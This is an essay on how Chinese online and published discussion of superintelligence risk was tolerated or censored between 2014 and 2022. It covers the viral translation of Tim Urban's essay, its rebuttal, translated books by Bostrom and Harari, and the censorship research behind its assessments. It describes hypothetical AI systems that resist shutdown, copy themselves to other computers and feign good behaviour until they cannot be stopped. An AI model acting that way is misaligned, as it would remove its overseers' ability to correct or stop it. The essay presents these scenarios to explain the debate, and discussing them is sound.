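# Chinese online discussion of superintelligence risk before official endorsement, 2014–2022

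## The question, the platforms and the test of tolerance

In the mid-2010s, the idea that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity spread from specialist writing and science fiction into public debate, in China as well as in the West. China's top leaders first treated serious risk from advanced AI as a state concern in April 2023. Before then, could people in China say publicly that AI might end the human race, and did anyone stop them?

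According to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, foreigners who do not read Chinese sometimes assume that China has no conversation about AI risk. A weaker assumption is that the conversation exists but follows official cues. This can be tested against discussion from 2014 to 2022, because the top leadership had not yet given a cue on extreme risk, meaning the possibility that AI escapes human control and destroys, rules or permanently displaces humanity.

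### The argument about superintelligence

Suppose a company builds a program that designs AI systems as well as its own engineers do, and has it improve itself. Each version is a better designer than the last, so improvements come faster, until the company has a superintelligence (超级智能 or 超人工智能), an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Suppose also that the engineers gave the program a goal that seemed sensible, lowering the carbon dioxide readings at a set of monitoring stations. A weak program might propose wind farms. A very strong one could also tamper with the stations, or shut down the industry and farming that keep people alive. Nothing in its goal counts against this, because nobody wrote down everything else that people care about. If the engineers then try to switch the program off, it has a reason to stop them, because it can't lower the readings once it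 stops running. It might copy itself to other computers, or behave well until nobody can interfere. It doesn't need to hate people or wish to live to do this. Chinese writers call the result 失控 (loss of control), meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the system.

Sceptics question every step of the argument. Self-improvement may run into limits of hardware, data or time for experiments. A machine clever enough to outwit its makers might also understand what they meant, although defenders of the argument reply that it could understand a wish without being built to follow it. Engineers may find and fix the fault in weaker versions, but a stronger version might behave differently once it can resist. In Chinese, "strong AI" (强人工智能) usually means AI with general, human-level ability, but some authors also mean that it is conscious. A sceptic who denies that machines will ever be conscious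 may therefore believe he has answered the argument, which does not depend on consciousness. Another common phrase, "AI threat theory" (人工智能威胁论), is an often dismissive label for the view that AI endangers humanity.

Chinese writers made parts of the argument early on. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote that machines could run without pause, cooperate at any scale and recursively improve themselves, and that he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpasses the brain. According to Logogram, he was hopeful about the outcome but conceded that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

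### Where people read and wrote about it

WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, appeared in January 2011. In August 2012 Tencent added public accounts, which let a person or organisation send articles to subscribers. Applicants had to submit a photograph of themselves holding their identity card, but the number of accounts still grew from 2 million in November 2013 to more than 8 million at the end of 2014, according to Ng (2015), *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*. In the second quarter of 2014 WeChat had 438 million monthly users, compared with 157 million for Weibo, the Twitter-like service on which the government had cracked down in 2013. Public accounts then had no public comments, and users could not search for accounts by subject, so articles spread mainly because readers forwarded them to friends and groups. An article could be as long as an academic paper, which suited an argument with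 many steps.

Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, had 220 million registered users by 2019. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) describes most of them as technology professionals, computer science students and other highly educated people, so a Zhihu thread on machine intelligence was likely to draw replies from people who worked on it. On Bilibili, a video site popular with young people, viewers' comments move across the picture as a video plays. The platforms' audiences overlapped. Mao and Shi-Kupfer mention, for example, a widely reposted WeChat article from 2020 that praised a Bilibili video in which a journalism student at Tsinghua University questioned two researchers from the AI company Megvii about ethics.

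### How content control works

The Chinese state leaves most of the deleting to companies and makes them answerable for what their users publish. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that sites risk a fine or closure if they break the government's guidelines, and that a single site may employ up to 1,000 censors. Article 15 of the national rules on internet services bans content that opposes the fundamental principles of the constitution or compromises state security (*Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures*, China Daily's English text). A government white paper of 2010, which Ng quotes, adds superstitious ideas, the spreading of rumours and the disruption of social order. AI is not on the list, though an unsympathetic official could treat a prophecy of human extinction as rumour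 or superstition. Rules in force since March 2020 require platforms to review content before publication, review comments, screen content in real time and handle rumours (*Provisions on Ecosystem Governance for Cyber Information and Content*, China Law & Practice, 2020). Most of the cases from 2014 to 2022 fall under the older, vaguer rules.

The first control a writer meets is the keyword filter. A Chinese media editor told China Books Review (2026) that articles containing certain words will not upload to WeChat. The editor knows dozens of these words, even hundreds, and avoids them. Ng found evidence of the filter in his data. The expression 六四 (June 4, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown) occurred in only 14 of 33,934 published posts and one deleted post, whereas the less direct 八九 (for 1989) occurred in 426 published posts and nine deleted ones. When a sensitive word is rare among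 both published and deleted posts, the filter probably blocked it before publication.

People can read articles that pass the filter before censors delete them. King and colleagues watched posts in near real time and found that censors made the vast majority of their deletions within 24 hours. The editor who spoke to China Books Review puts the delay at a few hours. Officials once took four hours to get in touch about an article, and by then people had opened it more than 300,000 times.

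Propaganda departments also send newspapers, broadcasters and news sites confidential directives on what to leave out. Officials sometimes intervene personally, as in January 2013, when the propaganda chief of Guangdong province censored and rewrote the New Year editorial of the newspaper *Southern Weekend*.

Much of the rest is self-censorship. WeChatscope, a University of Hong Kong project, revisits WeChat articles to see which have disappeared, and through 2018 it followed more than 4,000 public accounts. *Censored on WeChat*, by project members Wang and Fan (2019), reports that roughly 11,000 of 1.04 million articles disappeared, about one in a hundred. For 8,092 of them, the notice left behind named the publisher as having deleted the article. Authors have reason to be nervous, because a post that cites unofficial sources can bring a charge of rumour-spreading once it has been shared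 more than 500 times. They also don't know exactly what is forbidden. After interviews with people in the trade, King and colleagues suggested that this vagueness may itself be a means of control, since people are more cautious when they are unsure where the limits are.

### What the censors look for

The best-known evidence on this comes from a 2013 observational study by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. They collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and checked back repeatedly to see which had been deleted. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and censors removed about 13 percent overall. To learn why, they traced 87 bursts of discussion to the events behind them and compared the deletion rate inside each burst with the rate outside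 it. When the event involved protest or could otherwise set off collective action, deletion rose by 27 percentage points on average. For government policies and other news it did not rise. Criticism of the state made no measurable difference. Censors removed about 80 percent of posts in bursts about protests and bombings, and about 10 percent in bursts about policy, whether the posts attacked the state or defended it.

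One of the most heavily censored events was a rush to buy salt, which had nothing to do with politics. It happened in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when a rumour spread that the iodine in salt protects against radiation. Censors removed the posts, apparently because the rumour was prompting large numbers of people to act.

An observational study misses posts that a filter stops before publication, so the same researchers ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). Between April and July 2013 they opened two accounts on each of 100 sites (97 leading blogging sites and three microblogs) and submitted 1,200 posts that their assistants had written by hand. They randomly assigned which account sent which kind of post. Posts about a current collective action event, such as a village protest over seized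 farmland, were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other news. Whether a post supported or criticised the government again made almost no difference. Posts about protests in Hong Kong, or about protests that took place only online, drew no extra censorship either. Automatic filters held back 40 percent of all submissions, and 63 percent of those never appeared, but the filters were so crude that they caught slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it.

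On this account, a Chinese essay about the end of humanity should have been fairly safe, because it does not call for protest and the threat it describes is a machine. Later research weakens that prediction. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) pointed out that much of the criticism in the 2011 data coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked the public for comments on policy. Tolerance of invited criticism is weak evidence that uninvited criticism is tolerated, and the paper recommends a more conservative version of the thesis. The 2011 data also predate WeChat's public accounts, where Ng found that censors removed many posts that threatened no one. Of the 150 deleted posts he read closely, dozens were rumours, speculation or misinformation, including dubious health claims and made-up science, and another 11 dealt with superstition and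 folk religion. Yang's *Censoring the Small Stuff* examined a much larger set of 28 million censored articles and found that most had no connection with politically threatening subjects.

Whether a post is deleted or its author reported also depends on who wrote it and how specific it is. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used a social media company's leaked documents and concluded that a user's influence often matters more than the content when platforms decide whom to report to the government. Tai and Fu (2020), in *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, matched 2,280 deleted WeChat articles with similar ones that survived and found that specific detail raised the odds of deletion. An abstract warning about machines in 2045 has little such detail. But a technological subject alone did not protect a post. Wang and Fan list the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which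 a Chinese scientist announced in 2018, among WeChat's ten most sensitive topics of that year. That topic involved a real event, a named person and a regulatory failure. If posts about AI risk were deleted or reported in these years, they were most likely ones that dealt with something equally concrete or came from an author with a large following.

### Four grades

To compare an essay, a film and a newspaper column, one needs a common scale.

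| Grade | What happened to the text |
|---|---|
| Removed | Censors, the platform or an author under pressure took it down, or someone suffered a penalty for it |
| Ignored | It stayed up, but so few people read or answered it that nobody had a reason to act |
| Tolerated | A licensed Chinese outlet or platform published it to a real audience and left it there, with no reported removal or penalty |
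| Promoted | A state body or party-state media put it forward with approval, by recommending it, reprinting it or giving it a prize |

Officials could tolerate an article without approving of it. Audience size separates tolerated articles from ignored ones. If officials could react within the editor's four hours to an article with 300,000 readings, then a piece that had millions of readers and survived for years had almost certainly come to somebody's attention. Coverage in party-state media (newspapers, agencies and broadcasters that the Communist Party or the government owns or supervises) is not always promotion, because these outlets also print claims to rebut them or because a famous foreigner has made them. An article in *People's Daily* that calls the AI threat theory overblown shows that the subject was open for discussion, but it promotes the opposite view.

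### What the evidence cannot show

Few traces of deleted posts survive. Ng's sample of some 36,000 WeChat posts ends in March 2015, and WeChatscope's public database of censored posts dates from 2018, so coverage is thinner for the years between, when newspapers began to write about AI much more often. Both projects also miss posts that disappeared before their software reached them. The archives face legal pressure too. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, has reported on Tencent's legal action against FreeWeChat, which preserves deleted WeChat articles. A dead link is weak evidence of censorship, because old articles can vanish when an account is closed, whatever their subject. Lingua Sinica also reported that at least ten universities shut down more than a thousand WeChat accounts in quick succession in November and December 2024.

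Search engines also miss material. Mao and Shi-Kupfer first searched for Zhihu threads on Baidu and found 760 entries. When Sogou, a rival search engine, began to cover Zhihu, they searched there and found another 363. Baidu had missed about a third of the combined total, and nobody knows how many entries both missed. Any count of what Chinese users wrote about AI risk is therefore a minimum.

Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret. If few people on a platform discussed human extinction, they may have been afraid to, or they may have found the subject silly or remote compared with the price of a flat. The authorities may have left an essay alone because they accepted it or because they thought it too fanciful to matter. Ng's test for filtered words helps with part of this problem. The Chinese phrases for superintelligence and for the AI threat theory appeared openly in headlines and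 book titles throughout the period, so there cannot have been a general ban on them. The test cannot detect self-censorship, such as a writer leaving out a sentence about the Party and AI.

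## The viral 2015 translation of an essay on superintelligence

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) explained superintelligence to people who had never thought about it. Tim Urban posted the first of its two parts on his site, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015. He is an American blogger who illustrates long essays with stick figures, and Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among his fans. That June, William Wang (2015) wrote in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") that someone had translated the essay into Chinese in February and that it had spread widely on WeChat.

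The WeChat copy had a new title, 人工智能达到奇点——最强论证文三部曲, roughly "AI Reaches the Singularity: The Strongest Argument, a Trilogy". The singularity is the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change society beyond prediction. The title presented this as having already happened, although the forecasts Urban relied on put superintelligence around 2045 or 2060. It also called the essay a trilogy, although Urban had written two parts. Wang does not say how many people read it, but he reports that ordinary people were astonished and that many asked whether AI had really reached the point where humans could only wait to die.

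On Zhihu the translation is usually credited to a user called 谢熊猫君, who posted it as an answer to a question about why Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were urging caution over AI. In the second part of the essay, Urban asks why these same three men are worried. Zhihu puts the answer with the most likes or replies at the top of the page, so one popular answer can be all that most visitors read. The site's vote totals are cumulative and don't show how many readers came in 2015 and how many came later. The translation was still circulating after AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, when a user of a Chinese programmers' forum linked to the copy in a Zhihu column, said they had first read it a year earlier, and added that it scared them to death every time.

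The Chinese online discussion began before Urban's essay. The earliest Zhihu thread on AI ethics that Mao and Shi-Kupfer found dates from 28 November 2014, eight weeks before his first part, and the earliest WeChat article dates from four days before the thread. The thread may be older, because they could date it only by one of its answers. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", so they would have missed a thread that asked about Gates, Musk and Hawking without using either phrase.

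### The argument as readers met it

Urban sorts AI into three levels: narrow AI, which does one thing, such as playing chess or planning a driving route; general AI, which Chinese writers usually call strong AI; and superintelligence. To explain superintelligence, he compares humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't build a skyscraper or even grasp that somebody built one, and making its brain run a thousand times faster would not help. A machine slightly above us might likewise do things we could neither do nor understand, and Urban expects any real superintelligence to be much further above us than that.

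Urban then tries to persuade readers that this could happen in their lifetime. In a talk on the same material, he imagined bringing George Washington from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as much, Washington would have to go back thousands of years, to people who lived before cities. Urban calls the time needed for that much change a "Die Progress Unit" and argues that these units keep getting shorter. He takes the general claim from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who expects the twenty-first century to bring a thousand times the progress of the twentieth.

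The rest of the first part moves from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence. Urban says general AI requires more computing power and a way to make the computer smart, and he ends with runaway self-improvement, which he calls an intelligence explosion. For dates he uses a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who questioned hundreds of experts at AI conferences. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that. Urban guesses that the gap will be 20 years, which puts superintelligence at 2060. He also cites a survey in which 42 percent expected general AI by 2030, but it was taken at an annual conference on building general AI, whose attendees are likely to think it feasible.

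In the second part, Urban, following Bostrom, pictures every species wobbling along a beam with extinction on one side. Every species so far has died out or is heading that way. Superintelligence would probably knock humanity off the beam, but perhaps onto the other side, where it has cured ageing and can no longer die out. The experts in the survey put the chance of a good or extremely good outcome at 52 percent on average, and of a bad or extremely bad one at 31 percent.

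Urban shows how the bad outcome could happen with a story about a 15-person company that builds a machine called Turry to write advertising cards by hand. Turry's goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it. It improves itself faster than the engineers expected. When it asks for samples of casual English, they break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone in the office starts to choke, and by the end of the day humans are extinct. Turry then covers the Earth with stacks of paper, every sheet reading "We love our customers".

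Turry kills people for the same reasons as the program told to lower carbon dioxide readings, and also because Turry needs the atoms and energy that people are using. Urban takes from Bostrom the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a machine does not give up the goal of writing notes when it becomes more intelligent. He compares the killing to a haircut, in which nobody thinks about the hair.

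Urban also rejects some easy solutions. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains, and one told to preserve as much life as possible might kill all humans, since they destroy more life than any other species. The best goal he has found comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who proposes that the machine do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Urban is still uneasy about trusting humanity's survival to a computer's interpretation of that goal. He adds that companies and governments are racing to build superintelligence, and the first to succeed may have given its machine a simple goal, intending to fix it later. At the end, he admits that his own wish for caution weakens when he thinks about the chance to avoid death.

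The story has weaknesses. Turry kills everyone with nanobots, invisible machines that copy themselves until there are thousands on every square millimetre of the planet. No such technology exists, and the essay includes an email from Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined the phrase "grey goo" for runaway nanobots, in which he compares that scenario to zombie stories. Urban would answer that a superintelligence could find some other method. This may be right, but it makes the claim hard to argue with, because he could say the machine is clever enough to get around any obstacle a critic names. He also calls attempts to confine a superintelligence laughable, but says much less about whether engineers might notice a program improving at that speed while it was still weak.

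### William Wang's rebuttal

Wang was a doctoral student in machine learning and language processing at Carnegie Mellon University. He published his reply in the June 2015 issue of the China Computer Federation's magazine. Its headline was a question: was the singularity a scientific theory of AI or junk science? He described Urban as a politics graduate with a commercial blog, and objected to unsourced hand-drawn charts and alarming terms such as "time travel".

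These opening complaints are half right. The essay does have a source list, with three books and some thirty articles, including several by sceptics. But some of the charts have no data behind them, and Urban admits in a note that he roughly guessed where to place the animals on his staircase of intelligence. The time travel is only George Washington's imaginary journey. Wang also presents the question of whether the new god will be kind as the essay's conclusion, but it ends only the first part, and Urban tries to answer it in the second.

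Wang first argues that the singularity does not qualify as a scientific theory. The US National Academy of Sciences defines a scientific theory as a well-founded explanation of some part of nature that draws together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Wang objects that the singularity has no strict mathematical statement, no proof, no measure that anyone could check and no repeatable experiment. He adds that in the ten years since Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, the idea had contributed nothing to AI technology and no mainstream researcher had worked on it.

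This weakens the part of the essay about accelerating progress. Nobody can measure history by how much change it would take to shock someone to death, so nobody can check the curve or say when it will reach a given point. But the danger doesn't depend on the curve. Turry kills people because its goal leaves them out and because it has become far more capable than they are, and the result would be the same if both conditions held in the year 2300. This is a conditional claim about a machine that does not exist yet, so Wang can't fairly ask for experiments on it. He could have denied one of the conditions, for instance by arguing that a system able to learn so much would also learn its makers' values, but he doesn't.

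His second and longest argument is about Kurzweil. He searched the paper archive of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's leading scholarly society, and found nothing by Kurzweil or on the singularity. In the DBLP database of computer science papers, he found only a few items from the previous 20 years, all either abstracts or pieces without data. He disputes the claim that Kurzweil invented speech recognition by tracing its history from Bell Labs in 1932 through Raj Reddy's doctoral work at Stanford to the statistical systems of IBM and Carnegie Mellon. He adds that Kurzweil takes 250 pills a day to live until the singularity and sells longevity products to his followers.

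Some of this criticism misses Urban's claim that Kurzweil made the first commercially marketed large-vocabulary speech recognition. The larger problem is that Kurzweil is the essay's optimist. Urban uses him to explain the good outcome, reports that perhaps three experts disagree with him for every one who agrees, and complains that his book of more than 700 pages spends about 20 on the dangers. Yet Wang lists the destruction of humanity by AI among the fears Kurzweil exploits. Even if everything Wang says about Kurzweil is true, the essay loses much of its case for immortality and for the year 2045 but none of its case for extinction, which comes from Bostrom. Urban recommends Bostrom's book as the most rigorous work on the subject, but Wang mentions neither Bostrom nor the handwriting machine.

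Wang's third argument is about the state of the field, which he knew first-hand. Speech recognition made many errors with children, old people and strong regional accents. Translation from Chinese or Arabic into English was poor, and he includes a photograph of a sign on which someone had copied the English text of a translation server error. Deep learning had raised accuracy in older tasks such as classifying images, but had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. He quotes his Carnegie Mellon colleague Eduard Hovy, who asked what use another one percent of accuracy was when no program could give the meaning of "buy" in "Xiao Ming bought a car". Wang concludes that there is no need at all to worry.

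This was accurate in 2015, and it probably calmed readers who had taken the WeChat headline literally. But it bears only on timing. Wang asks whether machines will surpass people within ten years, which is sooner than even Kurzweil predicted, who expected general AI in 2029. Wang's argument also relied on the weaknesses of machines at the time, and by 2026 language models could translate and reason well enough to make most of his examples obsolete.

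He addresses the mechanism only in his last line, where he borrows the Carnegie Mellon professor Justine Cassell's remark that there is no need to be afraid because the robots will be out of battery in 20 minutes. Urban had already dealt with pulling the plug, since Turry uses its hour online to store copies of its essential code on other computers. The real disagreement is over whether a machine could reach that stage unnoticed, and neither text argues it fully.

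*奇点降临* (2016) ("The Singularity Arrives"), a commentary published after AlphaGo's victory, came closer to describing the mechanism. It appeared in *科技导报*, a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology, when, according to China Daily, the country's technology industry was hotly discussing such ideas. It concedes that people had hyped the singularity and that most scientists were relaxed about it, because machines beat humans only where goals and rules are clear. It then proposes a testable definition of the singularity as the point when a computer can design a better computer, or a program can produce a stronger program. On this view, deep learning was close to that point or past it. But deep learning fits the definition poorly, because a network that adjusts its own connections during training has not designed a better way of learning, and the commentary itself grants that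 the basic learning mechanism had changed little.

Wang, a specialist, had called a widely shared article junk science in a professional magazine. This could have endangered whoever posted the translation, since Ng found made-up science and rumour among deleted WeChat posts of the same period. Yet there is no report that a platform or an official removed the essay or punished anyone for it, and the copy on Zhihu was still drawing readers a year later, which puts it in the tolerated grade. The people who argued over it were a blogger's translator, ordinary readers and a doctoral student abroad, and Wang did not ask anybody to take it down.

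### Western essays in Chinese a decade later

Western essays on AI risk drew large Chinese readerships again in 2025 and 2026. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, collected 61 mainland sources on four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Duff estimates that coverage of each of the last two reached more than a million readers. Zhihu threads about them had nearly 200,000 and 280,000 views. Most individual articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more.

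No comparable figure exists for 2015, so it is unclear whether Urban's audience was larger. The channels that brought such essays to Chinese readers had certainly become more professional. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, whereas Urban's readers had waited weeks for a translation. The tone was different too. Duff classed 85 percent of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on what they reported. A neutral summary may reflect respect or haste, so the figure doesn't show how many writers were convinced. Since the top leadership had already given an official cue by then, the later readership can't show whether such discussion needed one, and Urban's translation is better evidence on that question.

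When Urban imagined a hostile government reaching superintelligence first, his examples were Iran and North Korea. The four later essays all discuss rivalry between the United States and China, but only 43 percent of Duff's sources mentioned it, and for Amodei's essay the share was 18 percent. One near-complete translation, by the financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), left out the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat, and a headhunting firm's version replaced the Party with "large state entities". Since the originals remain freely accessible in mainland China and some of the sources discuss the rivalry openly, Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made most of the cuts.

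## Western books on AI risk in Chinese translation

Chinese publishers need permission to sell a translated book, so the Chinese editions of Western books on AI are firmer evidence of what the system allowed than the translation of Urban's essay, which its translator could post on Zhihu without asking anyone. When a state-run publisher issued a book by someone who thinks machines may cause human extinction, people who could lose their licence had judged it safe to sell.

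### How a foreign book reaches Chinese shops

Chinese publishers bought the rights to 16,115 foreign titles in 2012, up from just over 10,000 in 2004, according to *Censorship and Conscience* (2015), a report by the American writers' organisation PEN America. Each book needs an International Standard Book Number (ISBN), which the state gives only to a limited number of state-run publishers, so a private company has to find a state-approved partner. The regulator can cut the supply of ISBNs to a publisher that brings out controversial works, and the state can also fine or close it. In June 2011 the authorities shut the state-run Zhuhai Publishing House after it published a memoir by Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper owner who criticised the Communist Party.

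Such punishments are rare because publishers do nearly all the censoring themselves, before printing. The publishing regulations are as broad as those for the internet and leave editors to work out the details. The sexologist Li Yinhe divides forbidden material into "black" (politics) and "yellow" (sex). The writers PEN America interviewed most often named Tiananmen, Tibet and Taiwan, followed by ethnic minorities, Party leaders and Party history. Foreign books that avoid these subjects are often published intact, as Taipei Times (2013) reported of *The Da Vinci Code*.

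Permission to publish a book on superintelligence therefore shows that editors who knew the risks of publishing it foresaw no trouble, not that an official considered and accepted its argument.

### What came out, and when

| Year | Book | Chinese title | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 奇点临近 | China Machine Press |
| 2014 | Yuval Noah Harari, *Sapiens* | 人类简史 | CITIC Press |
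| 2015 | Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 超级智能 | CITIC Press |
| 2017 | Yuval Noah Harari, *Homo Deus* | 未来简史 | CITIC Press |
| 2018 | Yuval Noah Harari, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* | 今日简史 | CITIC Press |

CITIC Press, which belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, published four of the five books. Kurzweil's appeared in Chinese four years before William Wang's article attacking him. Bostrom's came out in the same year as the article, a year after the English original of July 2014. Bostrom compares people with gorillas, whose survival now depends more on human choices than on their own. Humanity's fate would likewise depend on a superintelligence, except that, as the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts it, "we get to make the first move".

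Chinese publishers also brought out *Our Final Invention* by the American documentary maker James Barrat and *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark.

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, explains in *Human Compatible* why he came to see his own field as a threat to humanity's existence. He proposes building machines that remain unsure what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. The Chinese edition, 《AI新生》, has the same title in the same characters as the 2021 Japanese edition (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *New Translations of Human Compatible*, 2021), so a search by title can turn up the wrong book. By the end of 2021, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang had endorsed the Chinese edition. Both were leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, one of China's top AI laboratories. Huang had wondered in 2015 whether AI would bring angels or devils. Zhang, the academy's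 chairman, also discussed the book and the safety of general AI with Russell at a major Chinese AI conference.

In *The Precipice* (《危崖》 in Chinese), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, from causes that include AI. The user gpcn wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, that people working on China and "global priorities" had helped support the translations of Russell and Ord. Some of the demand for these two books thus came from a small group with foreign connections.

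### What editors cut

CITIC had cut foreign books before. Its 2012 edition of Henry Kissinger's *On China* calls the events at Tiananmen an "incident" where Kissinger wrote "tragedy". It also omits "human rights" from a quotation of President Bush and two pages of Kissinger's conversation with the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping. Kissinger's spokeswoman told PEN America that he had authorised no changes. Other publishers removed the dissident Liu Xiaobo from a novel by Paul Auster, passages on homosexuality from a book about depression, and about 30 percent of a guide to men.

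None of these subjects bears on whether a machine could escape control. An editor nervous about *Homo Deus* would have worried more about Harari's remarks on China. He writes that Chinese leaders who flirt with Confucianism are mostly putting up a façade, and that the country's ideological vacuum makes it the most promising breeding ground for new techno-religions from Silicon Valley. Bostrom and Harari also discuss stronger world cooperation or government, but this was less awkward in China than it might seem. One reader of *21 Lessons*, in notes on the review site Douban, copied out Harari's complaint that Donald Trump offered no vision for the whole world and asked whether China's official slogan of a "community with a shared future for mankind" could fill the gap.

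The same notes show that CITIC left in some politically sensitive sentences. In one, Harari says that governments that control the media keep citizens from seeing the truth. In another, he attributes the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions to people who mattered to the economy but lacked political power. Harari did approve changes to the Russian edition of *21 Lessons*, which replaced discussion of the Putin government's lies with discussion of Trump's, according to The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Insists The Russian Edition Of His Book Doesn’t Change*.

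No Chinese publisher is known to have cut a passage on AI risk from any of these books. This is only moderately reassuring, because many of the writers PEN America spoke to learned about cuts long after publication, and few foreign publishers pay anyone to compare the two texts. But editors had little reason to make such a cut, and they wanted the books to appear. Prospect's *How my book on China and water was censored in China* quotes an editor at a small Chinese publisher who called translations "a very important source of information and ideas".

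### Harari fever

Far more Chinese people read Harari than any of the specialists. *Sapiens* is a history of humankind that ends by discussing its future. By 2024 about 243,000 Douban users had marked the 2014 edition as read, and its average rating was 9.1 out of 10. In 2015 it won the National Library of China's Wenjin Book Award, which puts it in the promoted grade, although the judges were honouring a work of history. In late April 2016 about 2,700 people heard Harari speak for almost four hours at a Beijing theatre, where he was "like a rock star", according to China Daily's *What makes us human* (2016).

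The Chinese translation of *Homo Deus* came out in 2017 and led the non-fiction bestseller list that May, when *Sapiens* was third. In *Leggere il futuro nella Cina di oggi*, the Italian scholar Laura De Giorgi cites Harari's Twitter account for the figure of 2.5 million copies of the two books printed in China. Journalists began to write about a "Harari fever" (赫拉利热).

*Homo Deus* describes a different danger from the one in Bostrom's book. Harari argues that living things are algorithms, that intelligence is separating from consciousness, and that systems with enough data will know people better than people know themselves. In his scenario, people let these systems make their decisions because the systems decide better, and most people become economically useless. No program escapes or fights its makers, and the change happens gradually and with people's consent, but it still counts as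 an extreme risk because it displaces humanity permanently.

Party-state media reported Harari's warnings about technology openly. In the China Daily article *In a tech world*, Wang Kaihao (2017) introduced Harari's *Homo Deus* as a book "revealing the threats posed by technology" and quoted his warning that emotional intelligence and art might not stay beyond the reach of AI. A year earlier, in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, Tong Weijing (童薇菁, 2016) had reported sympathetically on Harari's fear that the countdown for the human era had begun, and quoted his view that humanity would be in real danger if it left the future to biologists and engineers.

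De Giorgi nevertheless finds that the official press softened Harari's message. In May 2017 the newspaper *Beijing News* gave him much of its book supplement. The interview dealt mainly with the uses of history, and in a separate conversation the historian Sun Yue asked whether the Chinese ideal of unity between humanity and heaven could answer the challenges ahead. Harari thinks that old traditions, including Confucianism, have no answer. A review in the business magazine *Caixin* discussed his pessimism at length, then stressed "Chinese wisdom" and ended by quoting Xi Jinping. That October, People's Daily Online asked Harari what part China would play in the coming technological revolution, and he diplomatically praised its long experience of uniting different peoples. De Giorgi adds that Harari's examples of governments controlling people through algorithms never include China, which surely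 made him easier to invite.

### The Beijing talk and a reply from Shanghai

On 6 July 2017 Harari spoke on "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" at XWorld, a forum in Beijing. China Daily's *Israeli scholar and best-selling author makes China debut* (2017) called this his first appearance in the country, although he had drawn a crowd there the year before. Two days later *Wenhui Daily* held a public lecture in Shanghai on the human world under AI. An engineer in the audience said Harari had told Beijing that organic humans would gradually come to an end and that people now living would see inorganic humans move to Mars, and asked what the speakers thought.

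Yu Hai, a Shanghai professor, replied that Harari had contradicted himself. Harari accepts that all machines so far have intelligence without consciousness. But Yu said inorganic beings could end humanity only if they were conscious, so Harari's prediction assumes the consciousness he says machines lack. In Yu's view, a machine might read people's preferences, but it has no heart or lungs and can't understand why anyone loves *Hamlet* or the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Yu did not know whether engineers could one day give machines a "heart", but he trusted that people would refuse to because their own survival was at stake. *Wenhui Daily* (文汇报, 2017) printed the reply under a headline that called Harari's claim a paradox.

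Yu is right that a species of machines with a will to replace people would need something like a mind, but the argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on consciousness. He also conceded more than the headline suggests, allowing that algorithms could manage most people, whose habits are largely routine. Harari would have little reason to object to that. Yu placed his hope in a very small number of creative minds that obey no algorithm.

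Others on the platform disagreed with one another. The computer scientist Wei Hui of Fudan University listed technology getting out of control as a risk, but his examples were drones and driverless cars. The neuroscientist Lin Longnian thought humanity was unlikely to cause its own extinction, because environmental change had caused most past extinctions. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science, was much gloomier. When someone suggested that people and machines might evolve together, he replied that the merger might be only a gentle way of exterminating humanity. The newspaper, which the Shanghai authorities supervise, printed his reply too.

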